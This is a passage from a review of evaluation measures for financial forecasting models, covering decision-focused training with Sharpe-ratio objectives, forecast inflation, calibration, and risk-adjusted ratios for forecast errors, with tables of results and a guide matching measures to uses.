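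Several experiments favour trading objectives. *Signature-Informed Transformer for Asset Allocation* (2025) compared eight forecasting models on sets of 40 and 50 large American companies, and training on the decision gave higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratios than training on prediction alone. *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization* (2026) trained the same network with and without a Sharpe ratio term, using ten random seeds. The term improved risk-adjusted results and often reduced the maximum drawdown. Similarly, as described earlier, Jensen and colleagues did best by learning positions directly, with trading costs in the objective.

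Statistical error measures can keep training stable when a model is trained on a trading objective. The Sharpe ratio is the same for any size of position, so a model trained on it alone can make its positions ever larger. *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading* (2025) describes this problem and adds a penalty for prediction error. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) adds squared error because regret hardly changes with the forecasts near the best portfolio, which can make the training signal noisy or make it disappear.

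Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, found that training a model on decision quality can make its forecasts very inaccurate. When they trained linear models to minimise a smoother substitute for regret, the predicted monthly returns varied far more than actual returns. Trading costs help explain this. If each dollar traded costs $\kappa$, the optimiser replaces one share with another only when their forecasts differ by more than $2\kappa$, so a model can trigger a switch by exaggerating the gap.

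The table gives Sharpe ratios for 2020–2026, at one level of risk aversion, with monthly turnover in brackets.

| Method | Dow Jones companies | Eight broad funds | Ten sector and style funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 0.09 (93%) | −0.20 (83%) | 0.40 (90%) |
| Trained on the decision | 0.01 (96%) | 0.44 (87%) | 0.09 (90%) |
| Trained on the decision, moving 10% of the way each month | 0.58 (10%) | 0.78 (9%) | 0.57 (9%) |
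| No model, past average returns | 0.21 (25%) | 0.25 (9%) | 0.32 (16%) |

Decision training beat squared error on only one of the three sets. Turnover was just as high with squared error, so the training objective can't be the only cause of the high turnover. The slow adjustment helped most, but Wang and Hasuike didn't try it with the squared-error model. Their slow portfolios also started from equal holdings and stayed fairly close to them, so some of the improvement may come from simple diversification.

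Wright proposes a compromise that keeps the forecasting model and recalibrates its probabilities. His utility-weighted calibration gives most weight to errors made when a small change in the forecast would change the trade a lot, or when trading is expensive. In a simulated market with no predictable returns, needless trading on overconfident forecasts lost about 4.6% a year, while the recalibrated forecasts led to no trades.

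On equity index futures, the method cut average turnover from 12.1% to 9.6% and raised the Sharpe ratio from −3.62 to −2.29. The test covered only December 2025, and every version lost money, so not trading would have been better. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the uncalibrated forecasts hit trading limits, 16.0% in one place and 10.9% in another. Ordinary calibration, which ignores the trading decision, achieved about 80% of the reduction in losses, so correcting the statistical fault mattered more in this test than tailoring the correction to the trade.

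### Sharpe ratios for forecast errors

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) applies trading measures to forecast errors. The "return" in each period is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, so it is positive when the model beats the benchmark. The Sharpe ratio, Sortino ratio and maximum drawdown of these returns measure how reliably the model improves on the benchmark. If the returns are uncorrelated over time, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is their Sharpe ratio multiplied by $\sqrt{T}$.

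His main test uses forecasts of the American economy, not prices. These are three models' results for unemployment a year ahead, from 2007 to 2019, against a benchmark that extrapolates from past unemployment:

| Model | Average reduction in squared error | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained model | 48% | 6.1 |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 20% | 4.8 |
| Neural network | 18% | 0.5 |

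The random forest and the neural network look equally good on average, but the neural network sometimes did much worse than the benchmark. When forecasting economic growth one quarter ahead, several models reduced the average error more than professional forecasters did. But the professionals rarely failed badly, so they had a Sortino ratio of 1.80, compared with 1.09 for the neural network. Results since 2021 are based on only 13 to 17 quarters, so Goulet Coulombe treats them as suggestive.

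He also introduces the Edge Ratio, which compares each model with its best rival in each period. It divides the total amount by which the model beat the best rival by the total amount by which it fell short, then multiplies by the number of rivals. A value of about 1 means no special advantage. A model that always comes second scores zero, however accurate it is, because the user could always have done better with another model. This makes the ratio useful for choosing models to combine.

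Adjusting price forecast errors for risk doesn't make them track profit more closely. In the ten-day example, measured against a forecast of zero, C's errors have a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.96 and B's have a ratio of −0.19. C never forecasts worse than the benchmark, but after trading costs it lost 0.2%, while B earned 3.7%. These ratios are more useful to someone who needs dependable forecasts for many purposes, such as a central bank, than to a trader.

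### Matching the measure to the use

| Use | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing models that rank shares, before choosing a trading rule | Rank IC, on the same months for every model |
| Checking that one model's errors are reliably smaller | Diebold–Mariano test on errors in returns |
| Checking calls of up and down | Pesaran–Timmermann test, with a size-weighted hit rate |
| Setting the size of positions | Bias and slope; calibration for probabilities |
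| Judging a full probability distribution | A proper scoring rule |
| Forecasting volatility | MSE, rank IC and how much the forecasts jump around |

R² and correlation on price levels are the least useful measures. In Sitaula and Opitz's tests, repeating the last close had a correlation of 0.9973 with the next one. A two-layer neural network had a correlation of 0.9968, even though its RMSE was 8% larger. Both round to 0.997, so correlation reported to three decimal places would not show that the network forecast worse than the last close.

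Unweighted directional accuracy is nearly as uninformative without a baseline. Wade's models correctly predicted the direction of next week's volatility 68–73% of the time, but HAR, which uses only each share's own past volatility, reached 70.7%. These rates would be very high for returns, but volatility is easier to predict because it tends to fall back after a turbulent week.
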